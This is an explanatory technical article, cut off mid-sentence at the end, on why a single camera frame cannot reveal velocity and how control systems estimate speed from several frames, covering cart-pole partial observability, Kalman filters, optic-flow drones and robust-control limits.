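# Inferring velocity from camera images in learned control, and the risks of relying on vision alone

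## What a single camera frame does not show

Vision-based control means using camera images to decide how a machine should move, as drones, robot arms and driver-assistance systems do. In classical systems, an engineer writes out the steps from image to command, such as finding an object, measuring its position, calculating its speed and applying a formula. In learned control, a neural network (a mathematical function with many numbers that are set by training) replaces some or all of those steps. In both kinds of system, the controller usually needs to know where things are and how fast they are moving, but a single image does not show speed, however sharp the camera is.

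The textbook example is a pole hinged to the top of a cart on a straight track. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. Four numbers describe the system at any moment: the cart's position $x$ and speed $\dot x$, and the pole's angle from the vertical $\theta$ and angular speed $\dot\theta$. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a simulated version for testing reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), the controller receives all four at every step and chooses only whether to push left or right with a fixed force. From a single sharp photograph, one could measure at most the position and the angle, not the two speeds.

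### Identical pictures, opposite actions

Suppose the cart is at rest in the middle of the track and the pole is exactly upright, but rotating at 20 degrees per second, either to the right or to the left. A photograph looks the same in both cases, yet the controller must push the cart to the right if the pole is rotating right, to bring the cart back under it, and to the left if the pole is rotating left. A deterministic controller that reads only the photograph gives the same output in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random does not solve the problem. If the controller pushes right with probability $p$, it acts correctly with probability $p$ in the first case and $1-p$ in the second, so in at least one case it is correct no more than half the time.

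A single photograph of a leaning pole also does not show which way the pole will fall. For simplicity, suppose that the hinge stays still, the pole is one metre long with all its mass at the tip, and the angles are small. Then $\ddot\theta = \lambda^2\theta$ with $\lambda = \sqrt{g/\ell} \approx 3.1$ per second, and the side on which the pole lands depends on the sign of $\theta + \dot\theta/\lambda$. A pole that leans 2 degrees to the right will still fall to the left if it is rotating left faster than about 6 degrees per second.

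The same equation shows what the missing speed is for. Let the controller's push subtract $u = k\theta + d\dot\theta$ from the angular acceleration. The pole then obeys

$$\ddot\theta + d\,\dot\theta + (k-\lambda^2)\,\theta = 0,$$

which is the equation of a spring with damping $d$. A large enough $k$ pulls the pole back towards upright, but only $d$ takes energy out of the swing. A controller that acts on the current angle alone has $d = 0$, and the best it can get is a pole that rocks back and forth for ever. A cleverer function of the angle has the same defect, since a force that depends only on position conserves energy.

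In a paper that dates from 1999, Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues (2013) tested this in simulation by hiding both speeds from learning algorithms that made 50 decisions per second. They wrote that in this setting "there is no reactive policy that performs the task" (a reactive policy acts only on the latest observation), and the two reactive learners they tested failed. Their own algorithm learned to use a small memory of two to ten internal nodes, and it kept the pole up for longer when it had more nodes. They ran out of time at 500,000 iterations, so they did not find out whether it would ever balance the pole indefinitely or how much memory that would take. The inputs were also coarse bins of position and angle, not images.

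Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Frozen in a Frame* that even a powerful vision network cannot detect speed in a single image without motion blur. A renderer without blur draws the image from the configuration $q$ (the positions and angles) alone, so the image is $o = g(q)$. An encoder, the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, computes $z = E(o) = E(g(q))$. Since $z$ depends only on $q$, if the same $q$ occurs with different velocities, no calculation on $z can recover which velocity it was, whatever the size or training of $E$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also rendered pairs of starting frames with equal positions and opposite velocities, for the cart-pole among other systems, and the pixel difference was zero. A predictor that saw one frame therefore forecast the same future for both members of each pair.

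The proof has two practical consequences. If training penalises squared error, the best forecast from one frame is an average over the velocities consistent with that frame. When the pole is equally likely to fall left or right, the average angle is that of a pole that stays still. A photograph of the goal also cannot specify to a planner that the cart should stop there, because a cart racing through the goal position looks the same as one parked at it.

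A single frame can still give some indication of speed through motion blur or a visible speedometer. A controller can also infer velocity from position if the machine always passes a given point in the same direction at the same speed. Training data can accidentally come close to this last case. If every recorded run follows the same smooth motion, a controller that uses only one frame may seem competent until something knocks the machine off its usual path.

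### State, observation and belief

The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with the next action, determine what happens next. An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment. A policy is the rule that turns observations, or a history of them, into actions. The state has the Markov property, which means that once it is known the past adds nothing:

$$P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t-1},a_{t-1},\dots)=P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

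Adding the previous picture improves a forecast made from a single cart-pole picture, whereas a forecast made from the four cart-pole numbers gains nothing from earlier values. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) uses this difference to explain why networks trained on images represent velocity less well than networks that receive the state directly.

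A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$ and rewards $R$, and it always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. A partially observable Markov decision process adds a set of observations and a probability $B(s,o)$ of seeing observation $o$ in state $s$. A process can be partially observable even without noise. In the photographed cart-pole, every state produces exactly one picture, but many states produce the same one. In a partially observable process, the best action generally depends on the whole history. Meuleau and colleagues cite a proof that the best memoryless policy, even one that randomises, can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory.

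The history has a compact summary, the belief, which is the probability distribution over states given everything seen and done so far. After action $a$ and new observation $o'$ it changes by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \propto B(s',o')\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

After the first photograph of the cart-pole, the belief is concentrated on one position and one angle but spread over every possible pair of speeds. Once the controller pushes the cart, each pair of speeds would produce a different second photograph, so only the pair that matches the actual photograph remains in the belief. A controller could treat the belief itself as the state and act optimally on it, but Meuleau and colleagues note that the exact calculation is intractable for most problems because it searches a continuous space of distributions, so working systems store something smaller than the full belief.

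Atari games are the best-known example of a task that researchers often treat as fully observed although a single frame is not enough. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the software that turned these console games into a test bed, provides one game screen per step by default, with 160 by 210 pixels of 7 bits each, or about 235,000 bits. The console's memory holds 128 bytes, about a thousand bits. According to *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), those bytes describe the game's state completely, yet for many games one screen does not determine it. In Pong, for example, the screen shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes the task as partially observed and formally treats the complete sequence so far as the state. In practice, researchers usually feed the network the last four screens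 together. Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that loosely equating screens with states hides a real choice, since performance changes a good deal with how many frames the software stacks or skips.

### When a second frame is enough

Control engineers use the word observability for the question of whether measurements over time pin down the state. The simplest example is a point that slides along a line with nothing pushing it. Let $p$ be its position, $v$ its velocity and $\Delta$ the time between frames, and let the camera measure position only:

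$$\begin{pmatrix}p_{k+1}\\ v_{k+1}\end{pmatrix}=A\begin{pmatrix}p_k\\ v_k\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&\Delta\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad y_k=C\begin{pmatrix}p_k\\ v_k\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first frame gives $y_0 = p_0$, and any velocity at all is compatible with it. The second gives $y_1 = p_0 + \Delta v_0$. Written together,

$$\begin{pmatrix}y_0\\ y_1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}C\\ CA\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p_0\\ v_0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&\Delta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p_0\\ v_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

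The two-row matrix on the right is the observability matrix, and its rank is the number of independent rows. The first row alone has rank 1, which is not enough to determine two unknowns. Both rows together have determinant $\Delta$, which is not zero, so the rank is 2 and the velocity is $v_0 = (y_1-y_0)/\Delta$. For a linear system with $n$ state variables, the observability matrix stacks $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$, and the measurements determine the state if and only if its rank is $n$. The cart-pole near upright has four unknowns but needs only two frames, because each frame gives both a position and an angle.

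This works only if the dynamics are known. One can subtract the effect of a known push, but an unknown steady acceleration $a$ adds $\tfrac12 a\Delta^2$ to the second measurement, so one can no longer separate speed from push using two frames. If $a$ is treated as a third state variable, a third frame brings the rank to 3. The test also ignores noise. If each position may be off by up to $\varepsilon$, the velocity may be off by up to $2\varepsilon/\Delta$, which grows as the frames come closer together, while the rank stays at 2. Zhang and colleagues caution that although a second frame makes velocity recoverable in principle, whether a given trained network represents it in a usable form is a separate empirical question.

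If the sensor instead measures velocity but not position, then $C = (0\;\;1)$, both rows of the matrix are $(0\;\;1)$, and the rank stays at 1 no matter how long one watches. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) contains a cart-pole game built this way. Arrows in the image show the speeds, but the cart and pole disappear after the first step, so the player has to remember where the cart started and add up the speeds from there.

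### What else a frame leaves out

A single frame omits more than velocity. Hafner (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom*, lists what the player's view in a 3D shooting game leaves out: anything outside the field of view or behind a wall, distances flattened by perspective, velocities, and facts about other rooms, such as whether an enemy there still exists. Without distance, several frames from one camera do not by themselves give a speed in metres per second, because an object twice as large, twice as far away and moving twice as fast produces the same images. Calculating the speed also requires a known scale, such as the length of the pole.

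A single frame of a physical machine also does not show mass, friction or delay. A loaded cart and an empty one can look alike but respond differently to the same push. Friction appears only in how motion dies down. Delay is easier to forget. If the motor carries out a command 50 milliseconds after the controller sends it, the commands not yet carried out are part of the state, because they affect what happens next, and no camera shows them. In the spring equation above, a controller that acts on the angle as it was $\tau$ seconds ago applies roughly $k\theta - k\tau\dot\theta$. The second term is negative damping, so the controller adds energy to the swing it should be damping.

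Velocity is still the standard example of what a single frame does not show, mainly for a physical reason. Forces determine accelerations, so the state of a mechanical system includes a velocity as well as a position for each way it can move. Even a sharp frame therefore lacks half the state from any viewpoint, whereas moving the camera may fix an obstructed view. The missing velocity is often easy to recover from additional frames, which cannot reveal an object that stays behind a wall. *Information Shapes Koopman Representation* (2025) describes pendulum and cart-pole tasks that use two consecutive images as one observation because a single image does not show velocity.

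Missing velocity is also easy to set up in an experiment. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) does so by removing the two velocities from the familiar cart-pole task, leaving only positions. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) lists obscured position or velocity as one of eight categories of partial observability, so a controller that copes with missing velocity may still fail in the other categories.

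### Explicit and implicit estimates

A system that infers velocity from several frames maintains a state estimate, which is its current guess of the state. An explicit estimate consists of numbers with names and units, such as a pole angle of 2 degrees and an angular speed of 6 degrees per second to the left. Classical controllers use explicit estimates, often from a Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a best guess and its uncertainty and corrects both with each measurement. An engineer can log an explicit estimate, compare it with a second sensor's reading, or reject it if it is physically absurd.

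An implicit estimate is an unlabelled pattern of network activity that the policy uses. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe two common ways to get one: join the last few observations into a single input, or use a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one time step to the next. (Machine-learning papers call that memory the network's "hidden state", which does not mean the part of the physical state that the camera misses.) With either design, no single number inside the network has to equal the angular speed. Training rewards good actions, so the information about speed may be spread across hundreds of numbers, mixed with information about position, and only as precise as the training task required.

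Zhang and colleagues split their network's representation into one part for pose, computed from a single frame, and another for motion, computed from differences between frames. The motion part is built to output exactly zero whenever the image is frozen, but its values are not in physical units. On the cart-pole, its correlation with the true velocity was 0.30 with a small image network and 0.91 with a larger one of a different design, so representing motion separately does not guarantee a good velocity estimate.

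## How accurately velocity can be read from frames

A system can in principle recover velocity from two frames, but the estimate may be too noisy or too old to steer by. The noise and delay follow from how precisely the system locates an object in each frame, the time between frames, and how many frames it combines. An engineer can measure all three before building anything.

### From pixels to metres per second

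Optical flow is the apparent motion of points across the image, in pixels per second. In a simple camera with focal length $f$ (expressed in pixels), a point at sideways position $X$ and distance $Z$ appears $fX/Z$ pixels from the image centre. If the distance stays constant and the point moves sideways at speed $V$, then

$$\text{image speed} = \frac{fV}{Z}.$$

Suppose an object crosses a camera's view at 2 m/s, 10 m away. If the camera has a focal length of 400 pixels and records 30 frames per second, the object's image moves 80 pixels per second, or about 2.7 pixels per frame. If the tracker, the software that finds the same object in each frame, is typically off by 0.3 pixel, each frame gives the object's sideways position to within about $0.3 \times 10/400 = 0.0075$ m, or 7.5 mm.

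### Noise against delay

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the position error in each frame and $D$ the time between frames. If the errors in two frames are independent, their variances add, so the two-frame velocity estimate has an error of $\sqrt2\,s/D \approx 1.41\,s/D$. In the example, this is 0.32 m/s, or 16% of the true speed, even though $s$ is less than a centimetre. A faster camera makes the two-frame estimate worse because $D$ is smaller.

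More frames help. Fit a straight line to $n$ positions by least squares and take its slope. With times $t_i$ measured from the middle of the window, the slope and its variance are

$$\hat v=\frac{\sum t_i y_i}{\sum t_i^2},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat v)=\frac{s^2}{\sum t_i^2}=\frac{12\,s^2}{D^2\,n(n^2-1)}.$$

For $n=2$ this reduces to the two-frame result. For long windows the variance falls as $1/n^3$, because each extra frame adds a measurement and lengthens the stretch of motion the line covers. With four frames, the error in the example falls to 0.10 m/s.

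The cost is delay. The slope describes the middle of the window, which lies $(n-1)D/2$ before the latest frame. At constant speed this does no harm, but if the object brakes at $a$, the estimate is too high by $a(n-1)D/2$. With braking of 4 m/s², the example gives:

| Frames | Noise (m/s) | Delay (ms) | Error from delay (m/s) | Combined (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 17 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
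| 3 | 0.16 | 33 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 117 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Three frames work best when the object brakes, but eight would be far better when it keeps a steady speed, so no fixed window suits both. The classical filter in *Adaptive differentiating filter* (Pavlov and Ruderman, 2026) adjusts the window at each step, using the longest recent one in which a single straight line passes within a set tolerance of every measurement. Pavlov and Ruderman recommend a tolerance just above the sensor's noise. *Adaptive Derivative Estimation via Stein's Unbiased Risk* (Murin and Ercan, 2026) combines estimates from several windows, giving most weight to those with the lowest estimated error.

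The formula can also be checked against Murin and Ercan's tests, which added artificial noise to drone positions recorded at about 33 samples a second and fitted lines to four samples at a time. On a smooth flight, the typical velocity error was 0.054 m/s with 2 mm of noise and 0.086 m/s with 5 mm. According to the formula, noise alone would cause errors of 0.030 and 0.075 m/s. Subtracting the squares of these from the squares of the measured errors, then taking the square root, leaves about 0.04 m/s in both cases. This is consistent with the rest coming from delay, since delay error depends on the flight and not on the sensor.

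Fitting a parabola instead of a line removes the delay error under steady braking but amplifies noise. A parabola through the last three frames has slope $(3y_2-4y_1+y_0)/2D$ at the latest frame. In the example, noise causes an error of 0.57 m/s in this slope, compared with 0.16 m/s for a line fitted to the same frames. *Entropy production and non-Gaussianity of fast processes at weak damping* (2025), a physics paper, also reports that higher-order difference formulas are more sensitive to errors in measured positions.

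A faster camera reduces noise in the velocity estimate if the window keeps the same length in seconds. At 120 frames a second, 13 frames span the same tenth of a second as four frames at 30. The delay stays at 50 ms and the noise drops from 0.10 to 0.07 m/s, provided the tracking error is still 0.3 pixel and independent from frame to frame.

### Errors that persist from frame to frame

Position errors in neighbouring camera frames are often not independent. If a tracker places the object 0.3 pixel too far left in every frame, the offset cancels and causes no velocity error. If neighbouring errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the two-frame velocity estimate is $2(1-\rho)s^2/D^2$. With $\rho=0.8$, and correlation that fades geometrically over later frames, the two-frame error in the example falls from 0.32 to 0.14 m/s, while the four-frame error falls only from 0.10 to 0.075 m/s.

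The independent-error formula overestimates the velocity error over short windows and underestimates it over long ones. As the window grows, the variance approaches $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times the formula's value, because each frame repeats much of its neighbour's error and so adds less new information. For $\rho=0.8$ that factor is nine, which triples the error. Murin and Ercan give the exact variance as $h^{\mathsf T}Qh$ for any filter weights $h$ and error covariance matrix $Q$. An engineer can estimate $Q$ by tracking an object whose motion an independent instrument records.

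Steady drift is worse because it is indistinguishable from motion. In the example, a tracker that slides along the object by 0.1 pixel per frame adds a false speed of 0.075 m/s, no matter how many frames the fit includes.

### Unknown distance and time to contact

Without a known scale, a single camera gives only the ratio of speed to distance, $V/Z$. If the assumed distance is 10% too large, the estimated speed is also 10% too large, and averaging does not reduce this error.

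A camera that turns at $\omega$ radians per second shifts the centre of its image at $f\omega$ pixels per second, whatever the distance to the scene. Rotation rate is therefore easier to read than speed, but a small unnoticed rotation corrupts a speed estimate. In the example, turning at one degree per second adds 7 pixels per second, which looks like 0.17 m/s of sideways motion at 10 m.

A single camera can still measure time to contact, the time until the camera reaches an object if the closing speed stays the same. An object of width $W$ has an image of width $w = fW/Z$. As it approaches at speed $v$, the image grows at $\dot w = fWv/Z^2$, so

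$$\frac{w}{\dot w}=\frac{Z}{v}.$$

Dividing the width of an object's image by the rate at which it grows gives the time to contact, because the object's unknown width and the focal length cancel. If the image is 40 pixels wide and grows by 10 pixels per second, contact is 4 seconds away, whether the object is a toy car nearby or a lorry far off.

At 30 frames a second, that image grows by only a third of a pixel per frame. If the tracker measures width to within 0.3 pixel, the error in the difference between two frames is larger than the growth itself. Using four frames leaves the growth rate uncertain by about 40%. Using sixteen reduces the uncertainty to 5%, but the estimate is then of the growth rate a quarter of a second earlier, when it was about 11% lower.

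Acceleration can restore the missing scale. de Croon (2015), in *Distance estimation with efference copies and optical flow maneuvers*, writes the ratio of vertical speed to height as $\vartheta = v/z$. Differentiating it gives $\dot\vartheta = a/z-\vartheta^2$, and therefore

$$z=\frac{a}{\vartheta^2+\dot\vartheta}.$$

If the acceleration $a$ comes from an accelerometer or from the known motor commands, this gives the height in metres. At constant speed, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the height can't be calculated. The formula also requires the derivative of a flow measurement that is already noisy. *TTCDist* (2022) presents two ways to recover distance from a single camera. Both need acceleration, though a small amount was enough when using copies of the motor commands.

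### When the image does not show the motion clearly

Most flow methods assume that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. If $I_x$, $I_y$ and $I_t$ are the rates at which brightness changes across, down and over time, and $(a,b)$ is the flow, the assumption gives

$$I_x a+I_y b+I_t=0.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. Along a straight edge, it determines only the motion perpendicular to the edge, a limitation known as the aperture problem. Through a small window, a long diagonal edge moving sideways at 80 pixels per second looks the same as one moving perpendicular to itself at 57 pixels per second. A common classical method, Lucas–Kanade, assumes that all pixels in a small window share one flow and solves their equations together by least squares. It works where the window contains edges in different directions, which is why trackers usually follow corners.

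On a blank wall, every brightness gradient is zero, so the optical flow equations give no information about motion. Some methods fill in such areas by assuming that the flow varies smoothly, and a neural network will also output a value there. These values come from neighbouring regions or from the training data, but they look the same in the output as measured ones.

Motion during the exposure smears the image by a distance equal to the image speed times the exposure time, so a 10 ms exposure smears the image by 0.8 pixel in the worked example. The smear is much larger for a camera close to a road. In *Planar Velocity Estimation for Fast-Moving Mobile Robots Using Event-Based Optical Flow*, Boyle, Kühne and colleagues (2025) calculate that a camera 0.6 m above the ground with a 60-degree view needs an exposure below 170 microseconds at 40 m/s to keep the smear under 1% of the image width,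 or 6.4 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide.

Many cameras also have a rolling shutter, which records the rows of an image one after another. If reading 480 rows takes 20 ms, an object that moves down by 24 rows from one frame to the next has travelled for an extra millisecond, and a calculation that uses the nominal 33 ms between frames overstates its speed by 3%. An upright pole moving sideways appears to lean slightly, because the camera records its foot later than its top.

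Errors in the time stamps cause velocity errors proportional to the object's speed. If each stamp is off by 3 ms, independently of the others, the interval between two frames is off by 4.2 ms, or 13%. The object in the example then seems to move about 0.25 m/s too fast or too slow. A stationary object shows no such error, so a test on a static scene will miss the fault.

### Measured errors in event cameras and visual odometry

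An event camera largely avoids motion blur because each pixel reports changes in brightness within microseconds, rather than as part of whole frames delivered at fixed intervals. Boyle and colleagues mounted one on a 1:10 scale racing car, pointing at the ground. They collected its events into images, computed the optical flow with a classical algorithm, and used the known camera height to convert pixels to metres. At an average speed of 1.5 m/s, the root-mean-square error against motion capture was 0.047 m/s forwards and 0.049 m/s sideways. Adding the turning rate from an inertial sensor reduced the sideways error to 0.029 m/s.

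The baseline was a visual-inertial odometry system, which reconstructs the camera's path from images and an inertial sensor. Its errors with a forward-facing camera were 0.050 and 0.047 m/s, so the flow method, which uses no inertial sensor, did about as well on this car. But the flow method took 60 ms to compute each estimate. Under 4 m/s² braking, that delay adds 0.24 m/s of error, five times what was measured.

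In a highway test on a full-size car, the same method gave a mean speed of 31.88 m/s, against 32 m/s by GPS. The test covered half a second of steady driving. Discarding flow vectors that disagreed with the rest reduced the standard deviation from 2.03 m/s to 0.64 m/s. The camera sat 0.635 m above the road, so if the suspension sank by 1 cm, the estimate would be off by 1.6%, or 0.5 m/s. Boyle and colleagues advise adding a laser distance sensor to correct for this.

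They also list results from a public driving benchmark, where the most accurate learned flow network had an average error of 0.84 pixel and took 120 ms, while the classical algorithm had an error of 2.52 pixels and took 39 ms. They chose the classical algorithm for its speed. Under the same braking, computing time alone would add 0.48 m/s of velocity error for the network and 0.16 m/s for the classical algorithm.

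Papers define percentage velocity error differently, so their published figures may not be directly comparable. *A Geometric Framework for Absolute Pose and Velocity Estimation with Event Cameras* (2026) divides the velocity error by the sum of the true and estimated speeds, so an estimate of half the true speed has an error of 33%, rather than the 50% that dividing by the true speed alone would give. In the paper's simulations, the error fell as the number of events increased, then levelled off.

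### The Kalman filter

A line fit treats every frame in its window equally and ignores everything older. A Kalman filter instead carries its estimates of position $p$ and velocity $v$ forward from frame to frame. With a constant-velocity model, it first predicts where the object should be, $p^- = p + Dv$. It then compares this with the measured position $y$ and corrects both numbers:

$$r=y-p^-,\qquad p\leftarrow p^-+\alpha r,\qquad v\leftarrow v+\frac{\beta}{D}\,r.$$

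An object further along than predicted is probably also moving faster than estimated, and the filter tracks this link as a covariance between the position and velocity errors. It calculates the gains $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the sensor noise and the process noise, a setting for how much the real motion may depart from the model. *Tracking Study* (Quigley, 1972), an introduction to these filters for radar, shows that the least-squares equations are a special case of the Kalman filter. The line fit corresponds to a filter with no process noise, which assumes constant speed.

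In the worked example, suppose the process noise allows for random accelerations of about 4 m/s² that change at every frame. After the filter settles, $\alpha$ is 0.66 and $\beta$ is 0.35. The velocity estimate then has noise of 0.09 m/s and a delay error of 0.19 m/s under steady 4 m/s² braking, both slightly lower than with the four-frame fit.

If the process noise is set ten times too low, at 0.4 m/s², the velocity estimate becomes very smooth, with noise of only 0.016 m/s, but it lags when the object brakes. An object braking at 4 m/s² from 2 m/s stops after half a second, when the filter's estimate is still 0.76 m/s. The filter's calculated uncertainty stays at 0.03 m/s because it depends on the settings, not on how well the predictions have matched the measurements. The fault does show in $r$, the difference between the measured and predicted positions, because the object is by then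 9 cm behind its predicted position, twelve times the measurement error.

If the moving object is the machine itself, the model can include the brake command, and the delay error disappears as long as the braking matches the model. If the road is slippery and the machine slows at 2 m/s² instead of 4, the second filter's estimate is 0.38 m/s too low after half a second. This error is more dangerous than the delay error because the machine is moving faster than its controller's estimate.

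In Murin and Ercan's tests on drone data, a constant-velocity Kalman filter had nearly twice the error of their adaptive method at 10 mm of position noise. On artificial signals with moderate noise, the Kalman filter had less than half the adaptive method's mean squared error. Murin and Ercan set the filter's process noise equal to the measurement noise and did not tune it. The filter's gains depend on the ratio of the two, so it smoothed no more at high noise than at low noise. The drone result is therefore stronger evidence against fixed settings than against Kalman filters.

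### Flying robots that steer by optical flow

Honeybees land by keeping the ratio of speed to height, $v/z$, constant, and a small drone can do the same without measuring speed or height. But a given change in thrust alters the ratio more when the ground is close. Suppose the controller updates every $T$ seconds and commands a vertical acceleration of $K$ times the error in $v/z$. Near hover, each update multiplies the speed by $1-KT/z$. Below a height of $KT/2$, this factor is less than $-1$, and every correction overshoots by more than the last. de Croon derived this limit for drones that land with a fixed gain. In his simulation with $K=20$ and $T=0.03$ s, the formula gives a limit of 0.3 m, but with 0.15 s of added delay the drone began to oscillate at about 0.7 m. *Embodied Visuomotor Representation* (2024) points out that most controllers based directly on flow or time to contact are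 stable only if someone tunes them for the expected distances and speeds.

De Croon turned the defect into a way of measuring height. A hovering drone raises its gain until it starts to oscillate slightly, and the gain at that point indicates how high it is. On a small commercial drone with classical vision software, a linear fit from gain to height had a median error of 0.28 m. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because he calculated it on the same data he used for the fit, and the drone's firmware still used sonar to carry out the velocity commands.

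de Croon, Dupeyroux and colleagues (2022), in *Accommodating unobservability to control flight attitude with optic flow*, asked whether flow could also replace the accelerometers that drones use to find out which way is up. A drone that tilts by an angle $\phi$ accelerates sideways at about $g\phi$. Let $v$ be its sideways speed, $Z$ its height and $p$ its rotation rate. For small angles, the flow $\omega$ straight below it and the first two derivatives of that flow are

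$$\omega=-\frac{v}{Z}+p,\qquad \dot\omega=-\frac{g\phi}{Z}+\dot p,\qquad \ddot\omega=-\frac{gp}{Z}+\ddot p.$$

Gyroscopes measure $p$, so the last equation gives the height, the middle one gives the tilt, and the first one gives the speed, all in physical units. But if the drone is not rotating, the term $gp/Z$ vanishes and the height cannot be determined. Only the ratios $v/Z$ and $\phi/Z$ can be, so the state is unobservable when the drone hovers perfectly still, which is what its controller is designed to achieve.

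De Croon and colleagues proved, for a simplified model with constant height, that control remains stable without the extra sensor engineers would normally add. When the estimate degrades, noise or a mistaken correction makes the drone rotate, and the rotation makes the state observable again. They tested this on a quadrotor with an extended Kalman filter, which approximates nonlinear equations as linear ones around the current estimate. The drone's roll angle had a standard deviation of 1.24 degrees while hovering, compared with 0.96 degrees when it used accelerometers. Height was the hardest quantity to estimate. The control loops used only the tilt and the raw flow, not the height or speed estimates, so the experiment does not show that such a filter estimates speed well enough to steer by.

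Hagenaars, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *All eyes, no IMU*, also replaced the gyroscopes. They trained a recurrent network to estimate tilt and rotation rate from an event camera alone, and the drone flew using those estimates. An optical flow sensor still supplied the velocity for holding position. On new recordings from the training hall, the typical error in rotation rate was 10.7 degrees per second, compared with 18.7 for a network without memory and 4.0 for one that also received gyroscope readings.

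The network tended to underestimate fast rotations. Hagenaars and colleagues suggest that the memory it uses to combine information over time also keeps it from following quick manoeuvres, much as a line fitted over a long time window misses quick changes. Its estimates lagged further behind when they used only a quarter of the camera's pixels. They attribute this to small changes in tilt going undetected until they were large enough to reach an active pixel.

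## How accurate the estimate must be to keep control

The same velocity error can be harmless in one machine and disastrous in another, because the controller acts on the error, the action moves the machine, and the camera then records the result. Take again the 1 m pole, whose lean grows at a rate $\lambda = \sqrt{g/\ell} \approx 3.1$ per second if nothing stops it. Let the controller use $k=20$ and $d=6$, which brings a tilted pole upright in a little over a second. If its angle estimate is wrong by $n$ and its angular speed estimate by $m$, the pole obeys

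$$\ddot\theta + 6\,\dot\theta + 10.2\,\theta = -20\,n - 6\,m.$$

A steady angle error of 1 degree makes the pole settle 2 degrees off upright, and a steady speed error of 5 degrees per second makes it settle 2.9 degrees off. To hold the 2.9-degree lean, the cart must keep accelerating at 0.5 m/s², so it uses up 0.6 m of track in about 1.5 seconds unless the controller also corrects its position. A scale error does much less harm. If the speed estimate is always 30% too low, the damping falls from 6 to 4.2 and the pole still returns to upright. Delay is the most dangerous, because this loop becomes unstable once the angle and speed estimates are more than 0.19 seconds old.

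Some machines need the velocity estimate less than others. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) reports simulated tests of policies without memory, with their velocity inputs removed and the reward unchanged. On the cart-pole, the time spent upright fell from 7.81 to 0.63 seconds. A double pendulum on a cart still reached the upright position in 99.5% of trials, but stayed there for 0.017 seconds instead of 8.88. The drop was much smaller for a robot arm, from 14.86 to 11.54 seconds, and for a humanoid, from 6.74 to 5.28. The paper attributes the smaller drops to damping from outside the policy, since the arm's joints have their own position controllers and the humanoid loses energy through contact with the ground.

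### A lower limit on noise amplification

Engineers describe the path from sensor noise to the controlled output with the complementary sensitivity function, $T$. If $P$ describes how the machine responds to commands and $C$ how the controller responds to measurements, then $T = PC/(1+PC)$. For the pole above, with noise in the measured angle,

$$T(s)=\frac{d s+k}{s^2+d s+k-\lambda^2},$$

where $s$ is the rate at which a signal $e^{st}$ grows, or $i\omega$ for a steady oscillation. At $s=0$ this gives 1.96, the doubling of a constant angle error. At $s=\lambda$ it gives exactly 1, whatever $k$ and $d$ are. By a theorem of complex analysis, the maximum modulus principle, the peak of $T$ over all steady oscillations is at least as large as its value at any growing signal. No controller for this pole can therefore bring the peak below 1.

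The growth rate $\lambda$ is an unstable pole, a mathematical term unrelated to the stick on the cart. In a simulation with 0.02-second steps, it corresponds to a growth factor per step of $p = 1 + 0.02\lambda = 1.063$.

An unstable zero is a growing motion that the measured output does not show. Suppose the camera measures only the horizontal position of one point on the stick, at height $\ell_0$. If the stick tips right while the cart accelerates left, that point can stay in place. For small angles, the equation of the stick then reduces to $(\ell-\ell_0)\ddot\theta = g\theta$, so the hidden lean grows at the rate $\mu=\sqrt{g/(\ell-\ell_0)}$. With the point at 0.9 m on a 1 m stick, $\mu$ is 9.9 per second and the growth factor per step is $q=1.198$. As the point moves down, the hidden motion becomes slower and more like an ordinary fall. At the bottom of the stick the two are the same,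 and the measurement gives no information about the lean if the cart is heavy.

At the zero, the machine's output vanishes, so $T(q)=0$, while $T(p)=1$ as before. If $p$ and $q$ are close together, $T$ has to climb steeply from 0 to 1, which forces a high peak elsewhere. To find how high, divide $T$ by $(\zeta-q)/(q\zeta-1)$, where $\zeta$ is the growth factor per step. This fraction has size 1 for every steady oscillation, so the division leaves the peak unchanged and only removes the zero. At $\zeta=p$ the result is $(pq-1)/(p-q)$, and the maximum modulus principle gives

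$$\max_\omega |T| \;\ge\; \left|\frac{pq-1}{p-q}\right|.$$

For a 1 m pole on a heavy cart, the bound is 2.0 when the measured point is at 0.9 m, 2.7 at 0.8 m and 3.6 at 0.7 m. A faster camera hardly helps, because the bounds are still 1.9, 2.6 and 3.4 even with infinitely short steps.

The peak also limits how wrong the designer's model may be. If $|T|$ reaches 3.6 at some frequency, a relative error of 1/3.6, or 28%, in the model at that frequency can destabilise the loop. With a peak of 2.0, the error would have to reach 50%.

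### Delay, stick length and gaze

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, use the same mathematics to explain why people find some sticks harder to balance on a hand than others. If the total delay from measurement to action is $\tau$, their bound in continuous time is

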